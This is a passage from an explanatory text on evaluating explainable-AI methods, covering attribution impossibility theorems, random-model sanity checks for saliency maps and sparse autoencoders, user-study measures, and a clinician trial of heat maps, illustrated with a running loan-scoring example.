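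They also ran a version on three familiar datasets about diabetes, German loans and criminal defendants, where the task was to predict whether a change would raise or lower the model's output. A random explanation would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, the best result of any method, although it had no way to examine the models. Its answers probably relied on general knowledge, such as that high glucose suggests diabetes, and were right when the tested model had learned the same pattern. When the researchers retrained each model without its most important feature, the language model's score fell (the paper gives both 0.60 and 0.68), while FAX went from 0.70 to 0.71. A test on a well-known task can therefore reward explanations that are plausible given general knowledge of the subject.

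### When an attribution can't answer the question

People also use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can't be relied on for this. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the attribution it would have got on its own.

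A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose a lender's score depends only on utilization, measured as a percentage. The baseline applicant uses 20% of her credit and our applicant uses 80%. Here are two possible models:

| Utilization | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 75% | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 80% (applicant) | 3 | 3 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 3 for both models. If the applicant lowers her utilization to 75%, her score falls in model A but rises in model B. She can't tell from the attribution which will happen, because the attribution depends only on the two endpoints.

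The theorem generalises this. Suppose we want to choose between two hypotheses about a model, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Let specificity be the chance that we accept the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance that we accept the second when it is true, each for the least favourable model. If we see only the attribution, then

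specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The proof works because a flexible model can behave in any way near the applicant and still produce any attribution, by changing its behavior somewhere between her and the baseline. The proof requires a feature that can take many values and a type of model with this flexibility, such as a neural network. Our loan formula has only yes-or-no features, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but a similar problem does. The Shapley values are the same whether the formula contains 4HU or 2H + 2U, yet correcting utilization lowers the score by 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

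Bilodeau and colleagues give an example where this matters. In an earlier study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the overall survival result. That doesn't follow in general, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

The limit concerns the least favourable model, and attributions may be more reliable on real ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages. For a simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, they prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attributions predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the feature matters locally at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both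 questions. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was near chance on images. The image result seems less important, because each feature was a single pixel and few people want to know what one pixel does.

A lender could avoid the problem by requiring that the score never fall as utilization rises, but then everyone would know the direction of the effect before calculating any attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, the lender can enter 75% utilization and look at the resulting score.

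An evaluator can't infer from the good mathematical properties of Shapley values that they will help an applicant decide what to change. This is not an objection to using them to divide up a total.

### Random models as a control

Evaluators can test an explanation method by applying it to a model that has learned nothing, much as medical researchers compare a drug with a placebo. If a heat map looks the same for a trained network and one with random weights, it can't be showing what the trained network learned.

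Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and measured how much the heat maps changed. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples. Heat maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomised. Those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals, stayed much the same when the upper layers were random. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which may be why people had found them convincing. Kim and colleagues cite this work as a reason to check claims based on heat maps by running the model.

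Passing the test doesn't show that a method is good. A method that produced meaningless numbers from the network's weights would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did. Alexander Binder and colleagues similarly showed in 2023 that uninformative heat maps can easily get high scores.

Failing the test is stronger evidence, but a faithful method can also fail. Binder and colleagues found that when only the upper layers are random, the most active parts of the lower layers still tend to influence the output most, so a correct heat map should stay partly the same. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the original results could be due to the choice of tasks. For example, in a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value zero. Gradient × input gives those pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's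 outline will always be visible.

The loan model has the same problem. Suppose we shuffle its three weights and get

s = 2.5HU + 4D + 3Q

The Shapley values change from (2, 2, 3, 2.5) to (1.25, 1.25, 4, 3), but delinquency and inquiries are still the top two, so the notice stays the same. One-at-a-time removal now gives (2.5, 2.5, 4, 3), and its notice changes completely. An evaluator who compared only the notices would fail the Shapley method and pass one-at-a-time removal, although both methods are exact for both models. An evaluator who compared the full lists of scores would see that both methods had responded to the change.

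### Random transformers

This control has also raised doubts about a common way of evaluating sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders produce too many features for people to examine, so researchers often have a language model read passages that activate a feature and write a description of it. They then score the description's accuracy by how well it predicts where else the feature will be active.

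Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia language models of various sizes and on versions of them with random weights. In many settings, the random models got similar scores to the trained ones, and also similar results on a standard measure of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the network's activity.

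Even a random network responds differently to different words, so it can have a feature that is active whenever the word "bank" appears. The description "active on the word bank" would be correct, but it would describe only the input, not anything the network had learned. The result shows that a high average score is not enough to establish that a trained model's features are meaningful, though it doesn't show that they are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend including random models as a routine comparison, along with measures of how abstract the features are.

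Simon and Zou's protein model passed a similar control, since none of the features from its shuffled version matched a biological concept. The two tests may have given different results because a feature can get an accurate description just by responding to one word or one amino acid, whereas matching a biological concept usually requires recognising a longer pattern.

### What user studies measure

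Random models can show that a score is uninformative, but they can't show that an explanation helps anyone. For that, researchers need people. The report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, separates several things that a study could measure. Here is how they might apply to a loan model:

| What the study measures | A way to measure it |
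|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Ask applicants whether they understand how the model works |
| Actual understanding | Ask them to predict the score of a different applicant |
| Error detection | Put a false entry in the application and see who finds it |
| Decision quality | Compare loan officers' decisions with and without the explanation |
| Trust | Ask officers how far they trust the model |
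| Reliance | Count how often officers switch to the model's answer after first disagreeing |

The two kinds of understanding can differ. If applicants feel sure that they understand the model but can't predict its outputs, the explanation has made them overconfident. Trust and reliance can differ too, since a tired officer may follow a model without trusting it.

Satisfaction and reported trust are weak evidence because false or empty explanations can increase both. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) cites a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which someone asked people queuing for a photocopier to let them go first. For five pages, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when told "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. For 20 pages, the empty reason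 had no effect. People may therefore look at reasons more carefully when more is at stake, but a survey with nothing at stake won't show whether they do.

Correct explanations can also mislead people. Sokol and Vogt report that people shown a decision tree tend to assume the feature at the top is the most important, which may not be true. They consider effective but incorrect explanations dangerous, and correct but ineffective ones a wasted effort. A study of the complete system can't separate these problems, so they recommend testing whether the content is correct before testing how well the explanation conveys it.

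Overall accuracy can hide whether people can tell a model's correct outputs from its wrong ones. The Dagstuhl report suggests an experiment in which doctors review a model's classifications of 20 tumour images, three of which are wrong. A doctor who accepts every answer would be right 85% of the time, and so would one who catches all three mistakes but wrongly overrules the model on three other images. The study should therefore report separately how often people accept correct outputs and how often they reject wrong ones. As the report recommends, it also needs a group that sees the model's answers without explanations. Otherwise, any benefit could come from the answers alone.

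### How few papers test with people

In her talk at the seminar, Simone Stumpf said that many studies of explainable AI never involve a human evaluation, though the published summary gives no figures. Ashley Suh and colleagues tried to count those that do in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). They found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 of these contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a study with people.

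The 0.7% is far below the 22% found by Nauta and colleagues and the 11% found by Moshkovitz and colleagues. Those two counts covered selected papers, and the count by Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a method. Suh's total probably includes many papers that only apply an existing method or mention interpretability in passing, and the search would have missed user studies described in words other than its search terms. The 0.7% is best read as a low estimate, but in all three counts, most papers didn't test explanations on people.

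Not every paper needs a study with people. Sokol and Vogt argue that someone who invents a faster way to compute counterfactuals can rely on earlier studies of how people understand them, and only needs to check that the new ones are correct. A paper that claims to help doctors or applicants does need such a study. Sokol and Vogt do not expect language models to replace human participants successfully, because each situation in which people use explanations is different. Kim and colleagues accept that they would need a study with people to confirm that FAX improves anyone's understanding.

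### A trial with clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. For example, one biased model overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

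| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy, without heat maps | Change in accuracy, with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the standard model, clinicians who saw heat maps gained slightly more, but the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably. The heat maps should have been most useful with the biased model, because they could have shown clinicians that it was using irrelevant parts of the image. They recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost, and that difference was not statistically significant.

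We can't conclude that heat maps never help people notice errors. The clinicians had only a few cases to learn what a suspicious map looked like, and more training might have helped. The heat maps may also have been too vague. But the study measured whether the heat maps helped clinicians notice errors, which a hospital would want to know and a survey of how much the clinicians liked the maps could not have shown.

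The lender could run a similar trial cheaply. It could give volunteers an application with a clerical error in the utilization figure, send half of them the notice based on Shapley values and the rest the notice based on one-at-a-time removal, and count how many in each group find the error. The second notice would probably do better because it names utilization, but the first would probably do better if the error were in the record of missed payments. A fair trial would therefore place errors in each entry about as often as they occur in real applications.
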